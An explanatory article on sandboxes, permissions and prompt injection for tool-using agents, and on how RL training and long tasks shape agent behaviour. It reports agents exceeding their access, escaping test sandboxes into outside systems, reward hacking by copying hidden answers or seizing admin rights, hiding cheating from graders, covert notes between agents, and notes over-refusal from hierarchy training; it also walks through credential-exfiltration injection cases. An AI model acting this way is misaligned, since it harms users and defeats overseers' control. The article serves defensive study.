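# Sandboxing and Permissions for Language Model Agents That Use Tools

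## What is a tool-using agent, and what can go wrong when it acts?

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. A tool-using agent is a language model that other software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the software carries it out, and the model receives the result and chooses again. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are tool-using agents for programmers. They read and edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer, often with the programmer's access rights, and can work for hours without anyone watching each step.

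A wrong command from an agent may delete a shared database or send a password to a stranger before anyone has read it, whereas a person can ignore a wrong sentence from a chatbot. Developers limit the harm agents can do mainly with sandboxes and permissions, which are both much older than language models. A sandbox is an execution environment that limits which files, processes and network addresses a program can reach. Permissions determine which actions run freely, which need a person's approval and which the software refuses.

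### The agent loop

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The harness is the software around the model, and it runs this loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's harness runs it.

The harness first assembles the context, which is the text the model can see at a given step. For Codex this includes general instructions, a list of the available tools with the arguments each one takes, a description of the sandbox and of when to ask for permission, the current folder, and the user's request. The model then produces either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. A call to run a project's tests looks roughly like this:

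```json
{"type": "function_call", "name": "shell",
 "arguments": {"command": ["npm", "test"], "workdir": "/home/dev/shop"}}
```

The tool call is only text, so nothing has happened on the computer yet. The harness compares the call with the permission rules and then runs it, asks the user, or refuses. If it runs the command, it adds the output to the context and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a message without a tool call.

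Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* follows the request "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts" through this cycle. The model first requests a test run, and three tests fail. It then reads the source file and the test file, edits the source, runs the tests again and, once they pass, writes a closing message. The harness can stop each of these five tool calls before it runs. When it refuses a call, the refusal goes into the context as if it were the tool's output, and the model typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

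Some tools can do much more harm than others. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), a paper on securing coding agents, divides tools' effects into reading files, writing files and executing commands. Execution is the broadest, since an unrestricted command can read secrets, contact the network, install packages or rewrite a project's history. Restricting a harness's file-reading tool therefore does very little if its command tool is left open.

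### An example task

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. Someone else has hidden an instruction in one of the files in the repository (the project's folder of code and documents). The instruction is to send the developer's credentials file, which holds the keys to the company's cloud account, to an outside address. When the agent opens the file while working on the test, the instruction enters its context along with everything else it reads. Its next tool call may run the test as the developer intended, or it may follow the instruction and upload the credentials.

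*Authority Is Not a String* lists several places where the instruction could sit: project documentation, instruction files that the harness loads automatically, reusable prompt templates called skills, source code comments, and command output. Reading the code carefully before starting the agent would not catch an instruction in command output, because that text does not exist until a command runs.

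### Prompt injection

The planted instruction is an example of prompt injection, a term from 2022 for instructions placed in content and meant to redirect an agent that reads them. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) describes an early demonstration in which Riley Goodside asked GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French. The sentence contained an instruction to ignore the request and print a taunt, and GPT-3 followed it.

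Goodside typed both parts himself, so there was no victim. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed that an attacker does not have to take part in the conversation. The attacker can put instructions on a web page, in an email or in a code repository, and wait for somebody's application to retrieve them. They called this indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing Chat and code-completion software. They argued that when a model processes retrieved text, the effect can resemble running a stranger's program.

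Prompt injection is hard to fix because language models do not enforce a separation between instructions and data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares it with SQL injection, an older problem in which an attacker types a database command into a field meant for ordinary data, such as a name. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by using a database feature that ensures the input is never treated as a command. A language model, however, processes both the developer's request and the planted instruction as text from which it predicts what comes next. Training and markers around untrusted text can make a model less likely to follow planted instructions, but the model still does not enforce the distinction. The article concludes that designers should expect some attacks to succeed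 and should limit what the system can do with safeguards that do not depend on a model.

Even a perfect separation of data from instructions might not be enough. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) describes an email that asks for a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. A filter that looks for hidden commands finds nothing suspicious. Whether the agent should act on the email depends on whether the claim is true, which the agent may have no way to check. Ignoring all such claims would block real approvals, while accepting them would let forged ones through. The paper argues informally that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this sort without also blocking some legitimate actions.

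The argument is strongest when the agent cannot verify a claim and legitimate requests look just like attacks, as with an assistant that handles refunds. The coding agent in the example task mostly doesn't face this problem. Repairing a test gives it no reason to send a credentials file anywhere, so a rule against doing so would hinder the developer's work very little.

### Where the harm comes from

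Prompt injection gets most of the attention, but an agent can do the same damage with no attacker involved. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* names four reasons for a dangerous action: overeager behaviour, honest mistakes, prompt injection, and a misaligned model, typically one that pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* adds misuse by the user, whether malicious or careless. In the example task, they might look like this:

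| Source of harm | What might happen |
|---|---|
| User misuse | The developer tells the agent to disable a safety check because it is holding up a release. |
| Honest mistake | The agent resets a database that it has taken for a test copy, and the database is the live one. |
| Overeager action | The test needs access to a service, so the agent uses a key it found elsewhere on the computer. |
| Prompt injection | The agent follows the hidden instruction and uploads the credentials file. |
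| A goal of the model's own | The agent plants a weakness in the code that serves neither the developer nor any outside attacker. |

Overeager action is the best documented of these in ordinary use. In one case from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in a project, and the agent issued a command to delete the copies on the shared server. In another, a user asked to cancel a job, and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Anthropic attributes the first to overeagerness. The second could be overeagerness or an honest mistake, depending on how the model interpreted the request, which is hard to establish from a log. The difference matters less for a harness, because the remedy in either case is to block the action.

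Newer models still have this problem. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, or submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. The company judged the real-world impact minimal. It also notes that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at reaching a goal by means nobody thought to forbid.

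There is much less evidence that models have goals of their own. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security exercises. Anthropic found that the models were reckless and tended to explain away signs that the targets were real, but it found no evidence of any goal beyond the assigned exercise. This finding calls for some caution because the company's first account relied on what the models wrote in their reasoning, which Anthropic acknowledged in the September assessment was a poor basis for strong claims about what they believed.

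### Reach, permission and trust

Isolation, permission and trust are easy to confuse. Isolation concerns what an agent can reach, permission concerns what it may do, and trust concerns whose content and instructions it should rely on.

In the example task, isolation determines whether the credentials file is visible inside the sandbox and whether the sandbox can contact the outside address. Permission determines whether the harness runs an upload command at once, asks the developer first, or refuses. Trust determines whether the harness screens the planted file and whether the agent treats its text as information about the project or as an instruction. Any one of these could prevent the leak, but solving one does not solve the others.

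Bolin explains, for example, that the Codex sandbox covers Codex's own command tool but not tools that come from outside servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools and data. Those tools have to enforce their own limits, even when a developer has switched on the sandbox. Similarly, Anthropic writes that "an audited connector isn't the same as audited data". A connector to a code-hosting site may pass every malware check and still deliver a poisoned document.

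*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes injection, which concerns what can reach the agent, from containment, which concerns what the agent can reach afterwards. What the agent can reach determines its blast radius, the most damage it could do with that access. Anthropic splits an agent's risk into the likelihood of a failure and the size of the damage, and reports that better training has reduced the likelihood, while the potential damage grows as agents get more access. An agent that runs with a developer's full access could damage the developer's cloud account, even if its only job is to fix one test.

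### Confinement, least privilege and complete mediation

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes an early version of this problem, in which a customer runs someone else's program on confidential data. The customer can already stop the program from opening other files, but the program could still send the data it needs for its work to the program's owner. Lampson called preventing this the confinement problem.

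Lampson's list of possible leaks shows how hard the task is. The program could write the data to a file its owner can read, or send a message to another program. It could encode a few bits in the bill for its services. It could also vary its load on the machine as a signal to another program. Lampson called this last method a covert channel, meaning a channel that nobody intended for communication.

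If a program keeps no memory between uses, forbidding it to call any other program is enough to confine it. Lampson called this rule total isolation and rejected it as impractical. He proposed instead that any program a confined program calls must be either trusted or confined as well. The same rule applies to an agent's tools. If a tool runs outside the sandbox, the user has to trust it, because the sandbox doesn't restrict what it does.

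The comparison with agents is not exact, because Lampson was worried about a program whose owner might have built it to leak. An agent from a reputable company can still leak if a stranger's text redirects it halfway through a task. But Lampson also noticed that a customer can see a wrong answer, while a leak generally leaves no sign, and this applies directly to agents. Anthropic reports that the logs of injected agents show only a successful, authorised request.

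*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight principles for designing protection, three of which recur throughout work on agents. Least privilege means that every program and user should have only the access the job requires. In the example task, the agent needs the repository and a way to run its tests, but not the cloud credentials. Complete mediation means that the system checks that every access to every object is authorized. Fail-safe defaults mean that the system refuses access unless a rule grants it. This makes mistakes easier to notice, because a mistake in a rule that grants access usually causes an annoying refusal, while a mistake in a rule that forbids access may let things through for years.

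Saltzer and Schroeder explicitly extended complete mediation to the time when a system is starting up. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that violated this requirement. The program processed material from a project folder before asking the user whether to trust that folder, so the check came too late even though it worked. Anthropic fixed this by making the program ignore the project's configuration until the user had agreed.

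Pirch and colleagues apply these principles to agents by comparing an agent with an operating system. The model corresponds to an untrusted user, tools to system requests, and the harness to the kernel, the core program that grants or refuses those requests. The comparison puts the checks outside the model, which seems right. It fits less well for identity, because an operating system can usually identify which user made a request, whereas a tool call does not show whether the developer's words or a stranger's led to it. All four open-source agents that Pirch and colleagues examined mixed trusted and untrusted text in one context.

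### Good behaviour and enforced boundaries

If a developer writes in the context that the agent must never send credentials anywhere, the instruction guides the model, but nothing enforces it, and later text can override it. Training is more robust, but it too only changes how likely the model is to produce each output. A model's good behaviour is therefore a probabilistic defence, and its strength is measured by how often it fails.

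A low success rate can still be a problem when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *p* at 0.1% and *n* at 100, this is about 9.5%. Real attempts are not independent, so the formula is only a rough guide. Anthropic reports that on a public test of prompt injection, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to earlier failures.

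Averages also hide cases where the model fails nearly every time. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that mixed routine steps with a request to send a credentials file to an outside address. Claude sent the file in 24 of 25 runs. The model's defences check for departures from what the user wants, but this instruction came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have stopped the leak, by blocking the outgoing data or keeping the file out of Claude's reach.

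An enforced boundary does not depend on the model's judgement. If the operating system blocks all connections from the sandbox to unknown addresses, the upload in the example task fails every time, whether the agent was tricked, mistaken or malicious. But the same rule also blocks a harmless download from an unknown address, even if the test needs it.

Boundaries have flaws of their own. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles because "no one knows how to build a system without flaws". Some flaws come from setup errors. In the four security exercises that Anthropic assessed, the models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In other cases the boundary works as written, but its rules allow too much. Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, could contact only approved addresses, one of which was the company's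 own service. Anthropic recounts that an outside researcher showed how a malicious file could get the agent to send a user's documents to someone else's account at that address.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August 2026, reports no case of an agent breaking through a correctly configured sandbox in the recent internal evaluations that ran inside the company's sandbox tooling. It does report misconfigurations that models had used, none of which compromised an outside system. This is a company's account of its own tests, but it suggests that mistakes in setting up a sandbox deserve at least as much concern as attacks on the sandbox itself.

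The two kinds of defence also fail differently. Whoever finds a hole in a boundary may be able to exploit it every time until engineers close it. A model's failures are scattered and harder to fix one by one, and further training can make them rarer but not rule them out. Least privilege reduces the possible damage in both cases. If the sandbox in the example task contains only the repository, a hole in the network rule could expose the source code but not the keys to the cloud account.

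## How are language models trained to use tools?

Training gives a model most of its skill with tools and much of its tendency to stay within a task. Developers now let models practise in sandboxes and reward the runs that pass an automatic check. The reward makes whatever behaviour led to the pass more likely in later runs, even if the developers did not want that behaviour.

### WebGPT and Toolformer

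A language model that has only learned to predict text does not know the commands of a new tool. For *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) built a text-only web browser with ten commands, such as searching, following a link and quoting a passage, and recorded people using it to answer questions. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 6,000 of these demonstrations, continuing its training on this smaller set of examples so that it would imitate them.

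Imitation alone was unlikely to make the model much better than the people it copied, so Nakano and colleagues also collected about 21,500 comparisons in which people chose the better of two answers. They then trained a separate reward model to predict those choices. Their best system wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. People preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time.

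They also tried reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. It helped less than picking the best of 64 answers. WebGPT could only run searches and follow existing links, but Nakano and colleagues warned that a model with access to web forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its own answer. Reinforcement learning would probably strengthen this behaviour once the model had tried it by chance, even if no demonstrator had ever done it.

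Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, needed only a handful of demonstrations for each tool. They had a model insert possible tool calls into ordinary text, ran the calls, and kept those whose results made the following words easier to predict. Take a sentence reporting that 400 of 1,400 participants, or 29%, passed a test. A calculator call that returns 0.29 just before "29%" makes that figure much easier to predict. Formally, a call survived if

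L<sup>−</sup> − L<sup>+</sup> ≥ τ

where L<sup>+</sup> is the prediction error on the following text when the model sees the call and its result, L<sup>−</sup> is the smaller of the errors with no call and with a call but no result, and τ is a threshold. Schick and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on the text with the surviving calls in place. On three tests of factual recall, it beat the best similar-sized model without tools by 5 to 19 percentage points.

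Toolformer's five tools only returned information, and the model could make just one call per input during testing. A coding agent has to make dozens of calls that change its environment and recover when one fails. Training a model to predict the next few words of a web page gives it little practice at either.

### Recorded runs and synthetic tasks

The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, shows how developers now train a coding model. The team first continued the model's general training on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly code and web text with some recorded agent runs. It then fine-tuned the model on examples that included agent runs checked by execution. From that model it trained several specialists, in areas such as software engineering and web development, and finally trained a single model to reproduce what the specialists could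 do, a step called distillation. The team also used reinforcement learning in executable environments.

A larger Qwen model, rather than human demonstrators like WebGPT's, produced the recorded runs for the first stage. It worked through tasks in several harnesses, including Claude Code and the open-source OpenHands. The team threw out runs that failed the task, never finished properly or contained malformed tool calls. Training on runs from one harness improved performance only a little in others, so a good result in one product may not carry over to another that uses the same model.

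Both recorded runs and reinforcement learning need tasks that a program can check. One of the Qwen team's methods starts with a pull request (a proposed change to a project) that fixed a real bug. The team separates the broken code, the fix and the tests, and an agent builds a container with a script that must distinguish the broken version from the fixed one. Another method inserts a bug into working code, and the team keeps the bug only if existing tests fail with it and pass again once it is removed. This yielded about 800,000 tasks. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a similar pipeline that produced tens of thousands of environments from pull requests, along with 1,827 synthetic environments for more general tasks.

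Training a model for tasks such as managing a calendar or processing an order requires tools specific to those tasks, and real services are awkward to train on. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes environments built from explicit rules, such as code, from environments that a neural network simulates. *SynthTools* (2025) uses a language model to simulate each tool, and its published collection has 73,883 tools and 79,925 checkable tasks. *AgentOmnia* (2026) argues that code is more stable than simulation and easier to scale than real services. Code seems safer for tasks with many steps, because a simulated tool's output in step 30 may contradict what it reported in step 3.

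Language models increasingly write both the training tasks and the checks that score them. In *OpenForgeRL* (2026), agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 build complete environments, including tool servers, mock websites, data and a script that scores success. A different model then attempts each task to test the environment. This testing matters because agents that build environments also take shortcuts. The Qwen team found that some of them satisfied the verification step in superficial ways, and had to filter out checks that did not work. Any faulty check that remains will reward the wrong behaviour every time the task is used in training.

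### One training step

The most common method in these papers is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *Advancing SLM Tool-Use Capability using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces to a 2024 paper by Shao and colleagues. GRPO has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the attempts with each other, whereas older methods train a second neural network to estimate how well each attempt should go.

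Suppose a model makes four attempts to fix a failing test, each in its own sandbox. The model picks its words partly at random, so the attempts differ. When an attempt ends, the training software applies the code change to a clean copy of the project in a separate grading sandbox and runs the tests there. *Sandman* (2026), a paper by Yan, Wang and colleagues on Amazon's training sandboxes, describes this procedure. The attempt scores 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail.

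The software then normalises the scores within the group:

A<sub>i</sub> = (r<sub>i</sub> − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Here r<sub>i</sub> is the score of run *i*, and A<sub>i</sub>, its advantage, measures how much better or worse the run did than the others. With scores of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5.

| Run | What the agent did | Score | Advantage |
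|---|---|---|---|
| A | Found the bug and repaired it | 1 | +1 |
| B | Changed the wrong function | 0 | −1 |
| C | Ran out of time | 0 | −1 |
| D | Found the official fix in the project's history and copied it | 1 | +1 |

Run D earns as much credit as run A. The credit applies to everything the model wrote in run D, so the update makes both the search for the official fix and the final answer more likely. The check also doesn't detect side effects. If run A had repaired the bug and also followed a planted instruction to upload the developer's credentials, the tests would still have passed and the upload would have earned credit.

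Copying produces a larger advantage when the task is hard. If run A had failed, the scores would be 0, 0, 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43, and run D's advantage would be about +1.73. If all four runs fail, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the comparison. So on a task that the model cannot solve as intended, only runs that pass in some other way have a positive advantage.

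The last part of the step changes the model. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Use Agentic Tasks* (2026) sets out the standard form. For each token, training tries to increase

min(ρA<sub>i</sub>, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A<sub>i</sub>)

where ρ is the token's new probability divided by its probability when the model made the run. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, a token in run A brings no further gain once its probability has risen by 20%, which keeps a single lucky run from changing the model too much. A separate penalty discourages the model from drifting far from a reference version of itself.

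This calculation leaves out tool output. The record of run A contains the model's own words and tool calls, along with file contents and test logs that other software produced. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that only tokens the model generated count towards the loss, the quantity that training reduces. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that without this mask on tool output, training would teach the model to predict text "it never chose". The model still reads the test log and acts on it, but it gets no credit or blame for the log's wording.

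### Sandboxes for training

Even a small experiment needs many sandboxes. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) uses 16 tasks per update and eight runs per task, so it needs 128 isolated environments at once. Agents edit files and install software, so each run needs a clean start. Otherwise, a fix left over from one run would give the next agent the answer. The sandbox must also keep its files and processes until the run ends. In Amazon's sampled runs, sandboxes spent 74–91% of their lifetime waiting for the model to generate its next action.

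Yan and colleagues report that Amazon created 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 training runs in two weeks of October 2026, and later had 11,858 running at once. In DeepSeek's larger system, one unit of about 160 machines serves around 3 million sandboxes a day, with a peak of about 380,000 at once, and a single job may request 32,000 (Huang, Tang and colleagues, *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*, 2026). *InfiX-V1* (2026) reports more than 100,000 sandboxes over training and evaluation, each in its own microVM with limits on network access and credentials. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes moving some training workloads to microVMs, where software behaves more as it does on ordinary Linux.

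At this scale, infrastructure faults can lead to incorrect rewards during training. Yan and colleagues tested 500 reference fixes, which should all pass, and found that 15 got different verdicts under different conditions. For 11 of them, blocking outbound network traffic alone changed the verdict, so a sensible security rule can cause a correct answer to receive a reward of zero. On two tasks, an empty change wrongly passed the tests. Before training starts, Amazon now checks that the reference fix passes and an empty change fails. *LEGO-RL* (2026) also reports environment failures that made rewards independent of what the agent did.

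Some of Amazon's faults were in the isolation itself. In one check, six sandboxes labelled as having no outbound access all reached the internet, because the software that created them had not installed the rule blocking that access. In another, an unrelated workload on the same cluster could run commands inside training sandboxes, so it could have altered files and changed a reward. Amazon has since fixed both faults. As in Anthropic's security exercises, the systems were not configured the way people believed.

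The agents also caused problems. One Amazon agent used a test-configuration file to bypass the tests, so the system now removes such files from agents' submissions. Huang and colleagues report that agents at DeepSeek searched the platform's logs for leftover answers, tried to forge user requests, and used software package services to find existing versions of the code they were meant to write. When DeepSeek restricted access to the files, one agent tried to get around the restriction and corrupted a file system, forcing it to shut down.

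Other damage at DeepSeek was accidental. One agent ran a text search over its entire file system and triggered a bug that crashed the kernel. Another was supposed to send attack commands to a separate target machine but ran them in its own container, which also crashed the kernel. DeepSeek now limits which files and internal channels an agent can use and gives each sandbox a network allowlist suited to its task. Huang and colleagues say these controls solve only part of the problem, and that checking the final output cannot reliably show whether an agent solved the task as intended.

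### OpenAI's review of its own training

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing security tests escaped their test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then examined how it had trained these models and published the results that August in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The company searched millions of training and evaluation runs for misbehaviour, checking the models' written reasoning, actions and final outputs.

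One case closely matches run D. An agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it could send inputs to a hidden copy and compare the outputs with its own. It gained access to where the hidden copy was stored and submitted an exact duplicate. The run earned a positive reward, so training reinforced the behaviour. Cheating became more frequent over the training runs that contributed to the incident, though most of it was more mundane, such as finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history.

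OpenAI also found that agents probed infrastructure outside the bounds of their task more often as one of these training runs progressed. Probing was especially common when tools or internet access were missing or broken. In one task, an agent had to publish a post on a test website and set its "updated" time to a particular value, but the interface did not allow this. The agent explored its environment, gained administrator access and changed the time directly. It, too, received a positive reward.

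Another task depended on online documents that the agent could not reach because it had no internet access. The agent kept looking for a way to get them and eventually tried, without success, to compromise an internal service that supplied software packages. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task, but it says that unreliable infrastructure and subtle setup errors make it hard to guarantee, across very large training runs, that every task has a legitimate solution. Impossible tasks may be a serious problem under GRPO because an agent that tries honestly and reports failure gets no credit unless the check was written to reward that.

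Probing increased during training, as one would expect if rewards were driving it. The increase is not proof, because models also become more capable during training and so find more ways out of a sandbox. But the individual cases show that probing was rewarded, and they bear out the warning in OpenAI's own WebGPT paper, published five years earlier.

Some agents altered their outputs or message logs to try to hide cheating from an automatic grader. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it found to manipulate records of tool use affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors, and that there was little evidence of attempts to fool human reviewers. In rare cases, agents also learned to leave each other notes in shared services. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat during the run that OpenAI examined, but more serious forms, such as sharing prohibited data,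 rose sharply.

OpenAI plans to add reward models that penalise unsafe behaviour throughout reinforcement learning, and to set thresholds at which staff must intervene in a training run. It acknowledges that deciding what to penalise is hard, because an unexpected shortcut is sometimes what the user wants.

### Training for safer tool use

The best-measured safety training teaches a model to rank instructions by their source. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI first proposed this ranking, called the instruction hierarchy, in 2024. In its current form, the hierarchy puts system messages from the model's provider first, followed by messages from the application's developer, messages from the user, and tool output.

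*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) precisely defines how a model should handle conflicting instructions. The procedure starts with the set of all possible responses and goes through the sources of instructions from the highest rank to the lowest. At each source, it keeps only the responses that satisfy that source's instructions. If no responses would remain, it ignores the conflicting instructions. For example, if the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, no response satisfies both, so the model should refuse.

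Read literally, this rule does not settle the case of the planted instruction. An agent can both fix a test and upload a credentials file, so the two instructions do not conflict. The rule blocks the upload only if a higher-ranked message forbids it, such as an instruction not to send credentials anywhere or not to act on instructions found in files.

For training, Guo and colleagues used simple tasks, such as including a certain word or keeping a password secret, so that failures would come from misranking messages rather than from a lack of skill. A short program grades each response. An attacker model writes the lower-ranked message, tries it on the current version of the model being trained, and revises it several times. The model being trained then produces several responses to the final message, and reinforcement learning favours those that pass. Some tasks contain harmless requests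 that look forbidden, and refusing them counts as a failure.

They trained GPT-5-Mini, a smaller OpenAI model, in this way:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on 16 tests of instruction ranking | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Score on an internal prompt injection test | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| Score on CyberSecEval 2, a public security test | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Tasks on which human attackers succeeded | 36.2% | 11.7% |
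| Chat responses preferred to those of an older model, o1 | 71% | 66% |

The perfect score on the injection test shows only that the model resisted a fixed set of attacks. The human attackers, who could adapt and earn a bounty for succeeding, still broke the trained model on more than a tenth of the tasks, although they needed more attempts. Having a second model check each response lowered the human attackers' success rate to 7.1%. When Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against the finished model, the attacker's success rate rose steadily.

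Besides slightly reducing chat quality, the training can make a model refuse too often. When Guo and colleagues left out the tasks with harmless requests, average robustness rose from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 95.0% to 83.1%.

Results elsewhere are weaker. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark on which open-source models scored roughly half as well when instructions conflicted as when they agreed. It also cites evidence that a claim of authority, such as expertise, can override the ranking in deployed models. Following the ranking perfectly would not have helped in Anthropic's February exercise, where the harmful request came from the user, or with the forged refund approval, which was a false claim and not an instruction.

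Another approach penalises a run for going beyond its task, even if the final result is correct. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) trains agents to make explicit safety checks and to refuse when necessary. The individual steps usually have no answer key, so a language model judges the run as a whole. If such a judge detected the copying in run D and gave it a 0, the scores in the worked example would become 1, 0, 0 and 0. Run A's advantage would rise to about +1.73, and run D's would fall to about −0.58.

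If the judge misses the copying, run D keeps its full credit, so the penalty favours copying that is hard to spot. This is a concern because OpenAI's agents had already tried to deceive their graders. Removing the project's later history from the sandbox avoids this problem without relying on a judge, because run D can no longer find the official fix there.

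## How do agents carry out tasks that take hundreds of steps?

The agent in Anthropic's example repaired its tests with five tool calls. Moving a whole program to a new database might take several hundred, spread over a day. The basic loop still runs at that length, but the context fills up, an early mistake can spoil everything built on it, and the session may end before the work is finished. Developers have added several structures around the loop to deal with these problems, and long-running agents usually combine them.

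### From a single loop to a team

The loop goes back to *ReAct*, a 2022 paper by Yao, Zhao and colleagues, who prompted a model to write a short thought, choose an action, read the result and repeat. The thoughts helped the model keep track of its goal, and the results gave it facts that it might otherwise have made up. In a text game about household chores, its success rate was 34 percentage points higher than that of earlier agents trained on the game, with only one or two worked examples in the prompt.

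A ReAct agent decides one step at a time, so it can spend too long on one problem and neglect the rest of the task. One remedy is to split the work between a planner and an executor. The planner first writes a list of subtasks, and the executor works through them, going back to the planner when one fails. A person can also read the plan before the agent changes any files. But the planner often writes it before seeing much of the project, so the plan may be based on a wrong guess.

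An orchestrator is an agent that divides up the work as it goes and hands pieces to other agents, called subagents. Each subagent starts with a fresh context and returns a short result. For example, a subagent might read forty files to find where a program opens its database connection and return only the answer. Subagents can also work in parallel. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes a version for programmers in which a lead agent delegates research, debugging and building to other agents.

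This works best when each request is well defined. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat each other like tools, with a clear input and output, but struggle when they must work together as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

### Summaries, notes and checkpoints

When the context is nearly full, the harness can have a model summarise the work so far and continue from the summary. Codex and Claude Code both do this automatically. A summary of 300 steps has to leave things out. If the developer said at step 4 to leave a certain folder alone and the summary omits this, nothing in the model's context at step 301 shows that the restriction exists. A rule that the harness enforces still applies, because its enforcement doesn't depend on the context.

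Summaries help within a session. For work that runs over several sessions, agents keep notes or a progress file in the project, recording what they have finished, what they tried without success, and what comes next. The agent starts the next session by reading the file. People and other agents can also read and correct it.

A checkpoint is a saved state of the project, usually made once the tests pass. If a later change breaks something, the agent can return to the last good version. Running tests between steps also reveals mistakes before the agent has built much on them. Restoring a checkpoint brings back only the saved state, though, and cannot undo a sent email or a leaked password.

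### How errors add up

Suppose a task has *n* steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability *p*. The chance of completing the task is then *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. With 99% reliability per step, an agent completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time. With 99.9%, it does so about 90% of the time. For a 500-step task, these completion rates fall to below 1% and about 61%.

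This is too pessimistic for most agent work, because agents can notice a mistake and fix it. Suppose a check after each step catches a share *d* of the errors and never flags a correct step, and the agent repeats the step whenever the check fails. The chance that a step ends up right is

*p* / (1 − (1 − *p*)*d*)

With *p* at 0.99 and *d* at 0.9, this comes to about 99.9%. A check that catches nine errors in ten therefore helps about as much as making the agent ten times more reliable. Testing less often can work nearly as well, at the price of more repeated work:

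| Set-up for a 100-step task | Chance of success | Steps needed on average |
|---|---|---|
| 99% per step, no checks | 37% | 100 |
| 99.9% per step, no checks | 90% | 100 |
| 99% per step, check after every step | 90% | 101 |
| 99% per step, tests after every ten steps | 90% | 109 |

The last two rows assume that each check catches 90% of failures and that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. Real agents' failures vary more. Many wrong steps, such as opening the wrong file, waste only a little time. But an agent that has misunderstood the task may repeat the same mistake on every attempt, and tests it wrote itself may be based on the same misunderstanding.

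### How long a task can agents complete?

The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task that it is predicted to complete half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

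METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts. The tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. An agent attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. METR then fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time, and finds the human time at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

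Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists METR's figures for several models from late 2025 and early 2026, including these:

| Model | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours |

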